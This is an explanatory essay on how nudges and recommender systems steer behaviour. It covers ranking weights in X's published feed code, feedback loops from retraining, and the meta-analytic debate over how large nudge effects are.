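# How nudges and recommendation systems direct human behaviour, and whether scale makes the difference

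## What are nudges and recommender systems, and when do they direct behaviour?

A person driving to work takes the route that a navigation app lists first. At lunch the same person buys a kettle from the top row of an online shop's results, and in the evening picks a film from the opening screen of a streaming service. These choices are free in the ordinary sense, since other roads, kettles and films were available. But software had selected and ranked the options on behalf of companies with an interest in the outcome.

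Behavioural scientists study nudges, which are changes in the way a choice is presented. Computer scientists study recommender systems, which are programs that select and rank items for a user. The two fields overlap because people now make so many choices on screens, where a program presents the options. How far nudges and recommenders direct behaviour is an empirical question. Answering it requires comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise, which popular accounts often fail to do.

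### Nudges and choice architecture

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" with their book *Nudge* (2008). They call the way options are presented to people "choice architecture", which includes the order of the items, their labels, and what happens if the chooser does nothing. They define a nudge as any feature of this architecture that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", a definition Sunstein (2018) repeats in *Misconceptions about nudges*.

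The standard example of a nudge is the default, the option that takes effect when a person makes no active choice. An employer can ask workers to sign up for a pension, or can enrol them all and let them leave. Workers have the same options either way, but *Nudging* (Sunstein, 2014) reports that automatic enrolment can raise savings significantly. Inertia explains part of this, and some people also read the default as advice about what is sensible. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) cites a comparison of European countries by Johnson and Goldstein, which found that about 98 to 99 per cent of people count as organ donors where the law treats them as donors unless they object. These figures measure formal consent, which includes everybody who never thought about the matter, and do not show how many organs were transplanted.

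Order matters too. Sunstein (2024) points out that people are likelier to watch a television channel numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, although switching costs them almost nothing. (Popular broadcasters may of course hold the low numbers to begin with, a difficulty that comes back with every ranked list.)

Bans, fines, taxes and subsidies are not nudges. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. The guide *What Is a Nudge?* repeats their example that putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not. By the same test, road tolls and half-price sales are not nudges. The word "significantly" in the definition leaves borderline cases, which might include a small delivery charge. Sunstein considers satellite navigation clearly a nudge, because it steers drivers but leaves them free to go another way. He also stresses that some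 choice architecture is always in place. A shop has to put some kettle first, so the useful comparison is usually between one arrangement and another.

### Recommenders as choice architects

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) defines recommenders broadly as algorithms that suggest items or provide solutions based on a user's preferences or requests. This includes the algorithms used by shops, streaming services, social media feeds and route planners.

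Mills and Sætra explain why the output of such a program is a form of choice architecture. They argue that designing a choice is essentially a matter of selecting which option to favour, and sometimes also which technique to use, such as a default or a remark about what most people do. The designer picks whatever seems most likely to achieve a given objective. A program can do the same if it has a set of candidates, a way to predict responses and a quantity to maximise. Mills and Sætra use the term "autonomous choice architect" for a system that both makes the selection and carries it out without a person approving each case.

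Mills and Sætra's main example is Facebook's News Feed, which, on figures from 2015, showed a typical user about 300 of some 1,500 candidate posts a day. The feed makes those 300 posts easier to see than the rest, which the user can still read by visiting friends' pages. Mills makes the same point about Netflix's homepage in a separate article for the London School of Economics. No human staff could arrange a separate page for every user in the time an app takes to load, so a program does it. People still choose the program's objective, its data and the parts of the page it may alter, which is why Mills and Sætra hold them responsible for the result.

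The argument is most convincing when the omitted options are a click or two away. In a catalogue of millions, a product on the fortieth page of results is only technically available, and it is doubtful that the arrangement is still easy to avoid. Mills and Sætra have a related worry about systems that keep adjusting to each person's reactions, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung named hypernudges. Someone who ignores one suggestion soon gets another, revised in response.

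### The user's response as the program's reward

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman draw on decision theory to model the relationship between a recommender and its user. They treat the recommender as a software agent, meaning only a program that chooses actions according to their expected reward. The program acts, for example by showing a certain film, and the user plays the film, scrolls past it or leaves. That response determines the program's reward and provides data for revising its estimates before it acts again.

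For each possible action, the program multiplies the value of each possible response by its estimated probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a click counts as 1 and anything else as 0. If a thriller has an estimated 12 per cent chance of a click and a documentary 8 per cent, the program shows the thriller. The calculation does not include what the viewer gets out of the film. The technical literature often treats the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click, as a measure of relevance to the user, but a higher rate does not always mean greater relevance.

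The model separates four ways in which a program can obtain the response that pays:

- **Coercion** removes some of the user's options or attaches conditions to them. A video site does this, mildly, when it will not play a clip until an advertisement has run.
- **Deception** gives the user a false idea of what an option is worth, as with a headline that promises a story the article does not contain.
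- **Trading** offers something that serves both sides. A hotel site asks whether price or location matters more, finds a suitable room and earns its commission.
- **Nudging** works through habits and mental shortcuts, without false statements and without much change in the pay-offs. A streaming service that starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it is relying on inertia.

This is a narrower use of "nudge" than Sunstein's. Sunstein objects to the idea that nudges by their nature exploit biases, and offers satellite navigation as a counterexample, because it helps a driver who has no bias at all. An honest route suggestion is therefore a trade for Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman and a nudge for Sunstein. The wider sense suits route guidance better, and it has the advantage of leaving open whether the user gains. (Which influences amount to manipulation is a further dispute.)

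This classification is hard to apply because a click from a well-served customer looks the same in the data as a click from a tired one. A program that learns only from clicks, or a researcher who has only the logs, therefore cannot tell whether a recommendation served the customer well or was just an effective nudge.

### What counts as steering

A system steers people when it changes their behaviour in the direction set by its objective, compared with what they would have done under a stated alternative. A navigation app does not steer a driver onto the ring road if the driver would have taken it anyway.

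*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) turns the comparison into a formula. For each user, it takes the distance between what the user does now and what the user would do if the firm took some action, such as introducing a new ranking. This distance could be the difference in minutes spent on a certain kind of video. The firm's performative power is the largest average distance across all users that any of its available actions could produce, so a good estimate for any single action gives a lower bound. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to traffic, where performative power is how far a platform could shift traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes. A high value shows that a firm can change people's behaviour a lot, but not whether the change is towards the firm's objective.

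The measured effect of a recommender system can depend on what it is compared with, as in two of the retail experiments that Pappalardo and colleagues review. Donnelly and colleagues, working with the furniture shop Wayfair, compared customers who saw personalised recommendations with customers who saw popular products. Lee and Hosanagar, at a North American film retailer, compared customers who saw recommendations with customers who saw none. The first experiment therefore estimates the effect of personalising the products shown, while the second estimates the effect of showing recommendations at all.

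Companies more often publish a different kind of number, the share of activity that passes through recommendations. Lecture slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) repeat a 2018 figure that recommendations reportedly drive over 70 per cent of the time people spend watching YouTube. Such a share doesn't show what people would have done without the recommendations. For example, a shop might sell 100 kettles, 60 of them to people who clicked on a recommendation. Without the recommendations, perhaps 50 of those 60 people would have found the same kettle through the search box, four would have bought another model and six would have bought nothing. By the company's count, recommendations accounted for 60 per cent of sales, but they changed only ten purchases, including six that would not otherwise have happened. The share can also understate the effect of recommendations,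 since somebody may notice a recommended kettle, not click, and come back for it a week later.

### Experiments, observation and simulation

A randomised experiment is the most direct way to learn what people would otherwise have done. Researchers randomly assign users to one of two versions of a system, so that the groups differ on average only in the version they see. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the difference estimates the causal effect. Platforms run such tests routinely but give outsiders little access to the results. Outside researchers can, however, run their own experiments. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results on the user's own computer, and they analysed tens of thousands of clicks without altering the search engine itself.

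In an observational study, researchers analyse behaviour without assigning people to different conditions. This makes the effect of a recommendation hard to isolate, because recommenders put promising items first. A hotel at the top of a list attracts bookings because of its position, but it is also there because travellers like it. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, could separate the two because the travel site Expedia had shown some visitors hotels in a random order. Position affected which hotels people looked at, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had looked at it. The average position effect was equivalent to $1.92, less than earlier studies had estimated without random variation, which suggests that in this case observational studies had overestimated the effect of ranking.

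In a simulation, researchers replace some or all of the people with a model. This lets them study effects over years, or across a whole city, that would be hard to produce deliberately. As Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) note, the method needs assumptions about how recommendations influence users and how users' behaviour then feeds back into the system. For example, a simulation can show what would happen if drivers followed an app's directions to a given degree, but it cannot establish that they do.

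Randomised experiments can mislead when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which statisticians call interference. The usual analysis assumes this does not happen (the "stable unit treatment value assumption"), but on roads it does. Suppose a commute takes 40 minutes when everybody uses the main road, and an app sends a random half of the drivers down a side road. The diverted drivers now need 30 minutes, and the others need 32 because the main road is emptier. Comparing the two groups suggests that the app saves two minutes, but it saved ten for the diverted drivers and eight for the others. If the side road is narrow, the comparison could instead overstate the benefit, because diverted cars delay residents who never opened the app. Interference also occurs on social networks, because a person whose feed changes will share different things with friends in the control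 group.

Pappalardo and colleagues suggest drawing the two groups from separate communities, which reduces the leakage between them. Shops need this less, because the recommendations one customer sees rarely affect what another buys.

Pappalardo and colleagues classified 144 articles by method, 53 of them on social media. They counted a study as controlled if it compared groups that received different recommendations, whether a researcher or an outside event divided the groups.

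| Domain | Controlled studies using real platforms or participants | Prevailing approach, and the survey's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Online retail, including music and film | 14 | Experiments outnumber observational studies of real data. Firms want to know what raises revenue, and customers interact little. |
| Social media | 10 | Observational studies, often with automated accounts. Experiments need the platform's cooperation. |
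| Urban mapping, including navigation, ride-hailing and holiday lets | 0 | Simulation. Companies guard their data, and drivers affect one another. |
| Generative AI | 0 | Simulation only, as of 2024. The services were new and their logs closed. |

The counts slightly overstate the evidence on how social media affects behaviour, because two of its ten controlled studies used automated accounts, which can show what a recommender displays but not how people react to it. The survey counted no controlled studies of generative AI, which reflects its date as much as any lasting obstacle. It also counted none for urban mapping, where the obstacle is inherent in the subject. Figures for how navigation apps affect a city's traffic therefore come mostly from simulations, some of which use real route suggestions. The lack of controlled studies does not show whether the effects are large or small.

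## How does a recommender choose what to show, and where does the steering come in?

A recommender works in several steps, though an experiment that compares a shop with and without recommendations tests them all together. The software records what people do, fits a model of their tastes, draws up a shortlist from the catalogue, ranks the shortlist and lays out the result on a screen. The service then adds people's responses to its data and retrains the model. At most of these steps, the company could have made a different choice, which would have changed what the same user saw.

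### From logged behaviour to a model of taste

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, distinguish explicit feedback, in which people state their preferences, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as purchases, searches and mouse movements. Ratings are clearer but scarce, because most people rate only a tiny part of a catalogue. Implicit data are plentiful but harder to interpret, because someone who did not click on a film may dislike it or may never have noticed it. Koren and colleagues suggest putting more confidence in repeated behaviour, since a person who watches a series every week probably likes it, while a single viewing might have had little to do with taste.

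A service can use these data in two main ways. In content filtering, it matches descriptions of items to a profile of the user. The internet radio service Pandora did this by having trained analysts score songs on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering uses the past behaviour of many users and needs no descriptions. In its simplest form, the program finds people who liked the same films as the user and recommends other films those people liked. Route planners can learn in a similar way from the roads that drivers take. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it has little data on a new user or a new film, which engineers call the cold start problem.

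Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that did well in Netflix's public contest to predict film ratings. Imagine a table with a row for every user, a column for every film and a rating in the few cells where a user has rated a film. To fill in the gaps, the program gives each user and each film a vector, which is a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. It then predicts a rating as a baseline plus the product of the two vectors:

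predicted rating = μ + b_film + b_user + (film vector · user vector)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_film is how far the film's ratings usually lie above or below that average, and b_user is the same for the user's ratings. The dot means the program multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results.

Koren and colleagues illustrate the baseline with an average rating of 3.7 stars, a film, *Titanic*, that tends to get 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer, Joe, who gives 0.3 less. Joe's baseline for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors have two entries, which happen to correspond to romance and spectacle. Joe's vector is (−0.5, 1.0) and that of *Titanic* is (1.2, 0.2). Their product is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the predicted rating is 3.5. A war film of average popularity has a baseline of 3.4 for Joe, but if its vector is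 (−0.8, 0.6), the product is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and the predicted rating is 4.4. The program would rank the war film above *Titanic* for Joe, although *Titanic* has the higher average rating.

The program learns the vectors from known ratings. It starts with arbitrary numbers, compares its predictions with the ratings and adjusts the vectors to shrink the errors. It also penalises large values, which limits how much a handful of ratings can affect the vectors. Say that Joe gives *Titanic* two stars when the program predicted 3.5. If the program corrects both his vector and the film's with a step size of 0.1, leaving aside the baseline and the penalty, its prediction falls to about 3.1. Because the film's vector has changed, Joe's rating also slightly changes what the program predicts for everybody else.

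The entries have no labels, but people can sometimes interpret them. When Koren and colleagues plotted Netflix's films by the first two entries, one ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

### The shortlist

A large service cannot run its most elaborate model on millions of items each time somebody opens the app, so it first narrows them down with a method that needs less computation. One example is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, which published much of the feed's code in 2026. According to X (2026), the feed draws mainly on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, one neural network turns the user's history into a vector and another turns every post into a vector. The program then takes the posts whose vectors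 have the largest dot products with the user's, as in matrix factorisation. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's blog post about the code, reports that a few thousand posts enter the process, 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown. The extra 15 can replace posts that a later safety check removes.

Fixed rules also remove posts, such as those the user has already seen or that contain words the user has muted. Some rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X uses a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches some innocent posts. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the code, a post labelled as spam can stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from recommendations to everyone else. The author still gets the usual reactions from regular readers but stops reaching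 new ones.

Steering at the shortlist stage is hard for a user to notice. Someone who scrolls far enough may reach a low-ranked post, but a post that missed the shortlist does not appear in the feed, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly.

### Ranking by predicted actions

To rank the shortlist, many services predict several possible actions and combine them in a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(finish) + w₃ × P(buy) + w₄ × P(share) + …

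Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take the action if shown the item. Each w is a weight that sets how much the action counts. The weights, unlike the probabilities, reflect the company's objective. A shop might give most weight to purchases, and could add a term for profit or for its own brands.

Suppose a video app has three candidates for one viewer, with the invented probabilities below.

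| | Celebrity quarrel | Bread-baking lesson | Comedy sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Probability of finishing | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| Probability of sharing | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Score if only clicks count (weights 1, 0, 0) | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Score if finishing counts heavily (1, 5, 0) | 0.55 | **0.75** | 0.42 |
| Score if sharing counts heavily (1, 1, 10) | 0.55 | 0.37 | **0.78** |

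Each set of weights puts a different video first, although the viewer and the predictions are the same. Even if every prediction were accurate, somebody would still have to decide which actions matter. If the viewer watches the quarrel under the first set of weights but would have watched the baking lesson under the second, the choice of weights has steered the viewer.

Staff at X write the weights as constants in a configuration file, which X published on 13 August 2026. Antipov lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

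The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that the particular viewer will take the action, as X's developers explain in a note they added to the code. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so some readers were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so at average rates the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

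The weights also change. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, about an earlier release in 2023, noted that platforms tend to change their weights often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's reading of the code from early December 2026, tracks the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 in December. The first two increases were exactly 10 per cent each, so they look more like manual adjustments than values learned from data. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Over the same months the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

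These weights make replies worth far more than likes, and people reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they enjoy. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined what this kind of objective does to a feed. They surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values and scored the posts in two of each user's feeds against the answers. One feed contained posts from accounts the user followed, and the other was "For You". Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them.

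Any feed that adds strangers' posts might show some gap of this kind. But Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also reports that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, which fits the explanation that the recommender's objective causes the gap. The study compares what the feeds contained, so it does not show whether the posts changed anyone's views.

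A company can give users control of the weights. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users inspect and change the ranking. Companies can also choose objectives that cover a longer period than the next click, though an objective based on months of future use might reward the recommender for changing the user's tastes.

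### What language models changed in the design

In older ranking systems, engineers chose which facts about a user and an item the model should consider, called features, such as how often the user had liked the same author's posts. X states that it has removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules. Its ranking model is now a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, which X adapted from its sister company's Grok-1. While a language model uses the preceding text to predict the next word, X's model uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what they will do with a candidate post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty such predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.

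X blocks the model from comparing candidate posts with each other, so that a post's score depends only on the post and the user. The service can then store scores and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed within three minutes.

X's statement about removing rules applies better to the predictions, which a bigger model now makes, than to the feed as a whole. People still set the weights on those predictions. For example, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20 if the two people follow each other. After the weighted sum, the published code makes further adjustments that people designed by hand. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5 per cent for the second and 43.75 per cent for the third, with a floor of 25 per cent. Another step replaces some high-scoring posts that are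 too similar to each other.

Language models also let a recommender judge what a post contains, whereas collaborative filtering used only people's reactions to it. X uses them to sort posts by category and to detect spam. Mick describes a newer label for posts that fish for replies. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with that label, but Mick could not confirm that this was in operation because the public code is missing one of the switches that control it.

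That gap shows a limit of published code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out that X had not disclosed its training data or the final model. X later added the weights and the training code, in August, with synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders can now study how X combines its predictions, but they can't check what the live model predicts for a real person or why, whereas a hand-made feature had a definition that people could read. Other companies, such as shops or streaming services, may have made quite different choices from X.

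### Position on the screen

People are more likely to click on items near the top of a list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate this effect by multiplying an item's appeal by n^−0.8, where n is its position. By this formula the second item keeps 57 per cent of its appeal, the fifth 28 per cent and the tenth 16 per cent. The tenth item would have to be about six times as appealing as the first for somebody to choose it instead.

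The formula is an assumption in a simulation, based on observed click rates. Expedia's randomly ordered hotel lists suggested that such rates can overstate the effect of position. Position in those lists affected only which hotels people looked at, so it probably steers mainly through attention. This steering matters most when people know little about the options or don't look far down the list.

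Posts may also appear on the screen in a different order from their ranking scores, so an analyst who has only the scores may not know what order users saw. X's default advertising software rearranges ordinary posts after the ranking so that advertisements appear next to suitable material, and it reserves the sixth slot for suggestions of accounts to follow.

### Exploration

A recommender can learn how people respond to an item only by showing it. Suppose one film has been shown 10,000 times and clicked 1,200 times, and a new film has been shown ten times and clicked once. The estimated click rates are 12 and 10 per cent, but the new film's true rate could easily be 3 or 25 per cent. A program that always shows the film with the higher estimate will never show the new film enough to measure its rate accurately. Engineers therefore add exploration, which means showing items with uncertain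 click rates to learn more about them.

In X's August code, exploration applied to posts with fewer than 1,000 views from authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. The program could lift one such post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. The code also included an optional method, switched off by default, that chose the post by sampling from each candidate's range of plausible like rates. This method occasionally picks a post whose like rate is uncertain, and stops picking it if people do not respond. By December, according to Mick, X had extended exploration to authors with up to 50,000 followers and offered their posts only to people who read the language the posts were written in.

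Exploration is a slightly odd kind of steering because it shows a viewer a post that the model did not rate among the best for that viewer, and much of the benefit goes to the author, later viewers and the company. A viewer probably loses little from a single such post halfway down a feed. Exploration also produces better data. If an item gets its place partly by chance, the response to it reflects the item more and the program's earlier rating less.

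### Training on choices the system influenced

Without such a correction, a recommender partly learns from its own effects. Suppose two films appeal equally to everybody, but the program happens to list one first. By the position formula above, that film might get 1,000 clicks and the second about 570. A model trained on the raw counts will score the first film higher, which keeps it at the top and adds to its lead.

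Chaney and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with 100 artificial users and ten new items in every round. Each user had fixed tastes and a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy each item. In every round, they chose one item they hadn't chosen before, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and its position in their list. The researchers mixed new items into the lists to represent things people discover elsewhere.

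They tested four common methods: ranking by popularity, content filtering, matrix factorisation and social filtering, which relies on the choices of a user's contacts. For comparison, they ran a recommender that ordered items at random and an ideal one that had access to every user's true tastes.

To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. If two people have each watched ten films, with four in common, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender, leaving the similarity beyond what the users' tastes would produce.

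When the researchers trained each method only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the difference then faded. When they retrained the methods every round on all the choices so far, every method except random ordering made users more alike than their tastes warranted. This excess similarity kept growing, but users did not value what they consumed correspondingly more. It also appeared when the researchers compared random pairs of users, and was strongest under popularity ranking and weakest under content filtering. Users who did worse than they would have under the ideal recommender tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

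Users could behave more like one another without their consumption becoming equally concentrated on a few items. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users' behaviour about equally similar, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly across items.

The simulated tastes never change, so the result concerns only what people choose. It shows that repeated retraining alone can make behaviour more uniform, even if nobody intends it. This is not quite steering as defined earlier, because the uniformity is a side effect of pursuing a different objective with data that the program had influenced. The simulation cannot show how large the effect is on a real service, where people also search, talk to friends and get bored, and where engineers may correct for position.

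Chaney and colleagues tried one such correction, weighting recorded choices differently in training to account for the influence of earlier recommendations. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, this could both raise the value users got and reduce the excess similarity. They also advise companies to record, with each choice, information about the recommender in use at the time. Without that record, it is much harder to tell which clicks reflected a person's taste and which reflected the order of the list.

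## How large are the effects of nudges, and what do they add up to across millions of people?

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a company's recommender, but behavioural scientists have tested older kinds of choice architecture, such as letters, forms and canteen menus, in hundreds of trials. Since 2022 they have disagreed about whether the average effect is moderate or close to zero. The size of the effect matters for recommenders too, because software can apply even a very weak nudge to millions of people.

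### The dispute over the average

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants, a method called meta-analysis. The studies measured different things, such as food eaten, energy used and money saved, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit, Cohen's d:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

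The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If lunches in a canteen average 700 calories with a standard deviation of 200, a nudge with a d of 0.4 cuts the average lunch by 80 calories.

Mertens and colleagues first reported an average effect size (d) of 0.45, which became 0.43 after a correction to the data. If outcomes follow a bell curve, 0.43 means that the average person who gets the nudge does more of the desired behaviour than 67 per cent of people who don't get it. If the nudge had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

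This average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Small studies make the problem worse because their results vary more by chance, and only those that happen to find large effects look impressive. Mertens and colleagues found that small studies in their data reported larger effects than big ones, which is one sign of this bias. They estimated that the average would fall to 0.31 after correcting for moderate bias and to 0.08 after correcting for severe bias. They thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case and kept the unadjusted average as their main result.

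Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that does not require choosing between "moderate" and "severe" publication bias. The method combines several statistical models. Some estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published than non-significant ones, and others use the relationship between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a very precise study would find. The method gives the most weight to the models that predict the data best.

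| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction | After correction, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as labels and comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, such as defaults and the arrangement of options | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
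| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

The brackets give the range that contains the true average with 95 per cent probability, according to the models. For all nudges together, the data were about as probable if the average effect was zero as if it was not, so they did not settle the question. The paper therefore did not show that nudges have no effect, though its title is easy to misread that way. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise results, the data favoured some average effect by about three to one, which they call weak evidence. They found much stronger evidence that information and assistance nudges have no average effect.

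The effects of structure nudges remain the most uncertain, and these nudges are also the closest to what a recommender does when it ranks films or starts the next episode automatically. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got overall averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they too are less pessimistic about defaults.

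Both replies leave room for individual nudges that work well. In the first version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15 per cent of nudges backfire, while some others have very large effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the replies' near-zero averages depend on their models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 per cent of the recorded effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired.

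Replication Index then uses the same models to estimate the average of the positive effects alone, and gets 0.26 from one and 0.44 from the other. That average can be this large even when the average of all effects is zero. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the positive ones average 0.40. So the figures mainly reflect how much the effects of nudges vary, and somebody choosing an untested nudge can't know whether its effect will be positive.

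The variation is more useful to an organisation that can test many nudges and keep the best. If a streaming service tries 20 versions of its opening screen, how well the average version performs matters little.

Later syntheses cover more studies but don't settle how large the effects are. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and training. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, reports that Hu and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges and found an average effect of 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29 and another gave 0.004, though Hu and colleagues warn that such methods can overcorrect.

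Average effects for narrower groups of nudges have also shrunk. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of telling people about others' health behaviour, and the small positive effect it found disappeared after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

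An average over canteen portions, pension forms and energy bills also may not mean anything. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages combine results that cannot sensibly be compared and include some invalid tests. For example, Replication Index traced one extreme result in the nudge data, a d of 3.08, to a cafeteria study in which customers ate more when they received larger portions. Everybody who finished the main course got the same score, which made the standard deviation artificially small. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

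### When governments ran the trials

Statistical corrections for publication bias rely partly on guesses about unpublished studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids this problem by drawing on the results of every trial, successful or not, run by two large "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services in the United States. It compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. All had yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether somebody got a vaccination or paid a fine on time.

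In the academic trials, a nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, an increase of about a third. In the nudge units' trials the average was 1.4 points, or 8 per cent more than without the nudge.

The size of the trials explains much of the difference. The working-paper version of DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reports that a typical academic trial had 484 people in each nudged group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formulas, a trial of that size reaches statistical significance only if the observed effect is at least 4.4 points. If the true effect were 1.4 points, every significant positive result would overstate it at least threefold. The typical nudge-unit group had about 10,000 people, so its results depended much less on chance to reach significance.

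DellaVigna and Linos estimated in the same version that a trial with no significant result had only a 10 per cent chance of being written up and published. In their final model, selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70 per cent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often met people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. The units also changed a default in only one trial, which DellaVigna and Linos left out of their analysis. The 1.4 points therefore reflect fairly weak nudges, though they cost almost nothing to send.

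The nudge units' average rise, from 17.2 to 18.6 per cent, is close to Maier and colleagues' estimate of d = 0.04 when both are expressed on the same scale. A standard conversion for yes-or-no outcomes multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by about 0.55, which gives the nudge units a d of about 0.05. An effect that looks negligible in a meta-analysis can still be worth the cost of sending an email.

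People who know the published literature tend to expect larger effects than the nudge units found. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the units' average effect, the median answer was 4 percentage points. Practitioners working on nudges gave a median of 1.95, much closer to the actual average.

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, offer a further explanation of the gap, which concerns what a trial counts as success. They examined 123 trials and found larger effects where researchers had measured outcomes narrowly, for example at one clinic or within a few days. They could test the idea more directly in a trial of text-message reminders about COVID-19 vaccination at UCLA Health, a hospital network in California. Within four weeks, the reminders raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. Vaccinations anywhere in California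 rose by only 1.0 point, since many of the people who came to UCLA Health would have gone somewhere else. After eight weeks the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the effect was on where and when people got vaccinated. (During a pandemic, getting vaccinated a few weeks earlier can still be valuable.)

An app that counts only what happens inside it has the same problem, because a film someone plays from its opening screen may replace one they would have watched on another service.

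### Hypernudges

In most of these trials, everyone in a group got the same nudge, but a recommender can give each person a different one and change it a moment later. Yeung called this a hypernudge in 2017, and Mills describes it as a system of nudges. A streaming service may change a film's picture, its place in the list and the timing of a reminder, and use the viewer's response to each change to choose the next. Each change may be an ordinary, weak nudge, so any extra strength has to come from matching nudges to people and from repetition.

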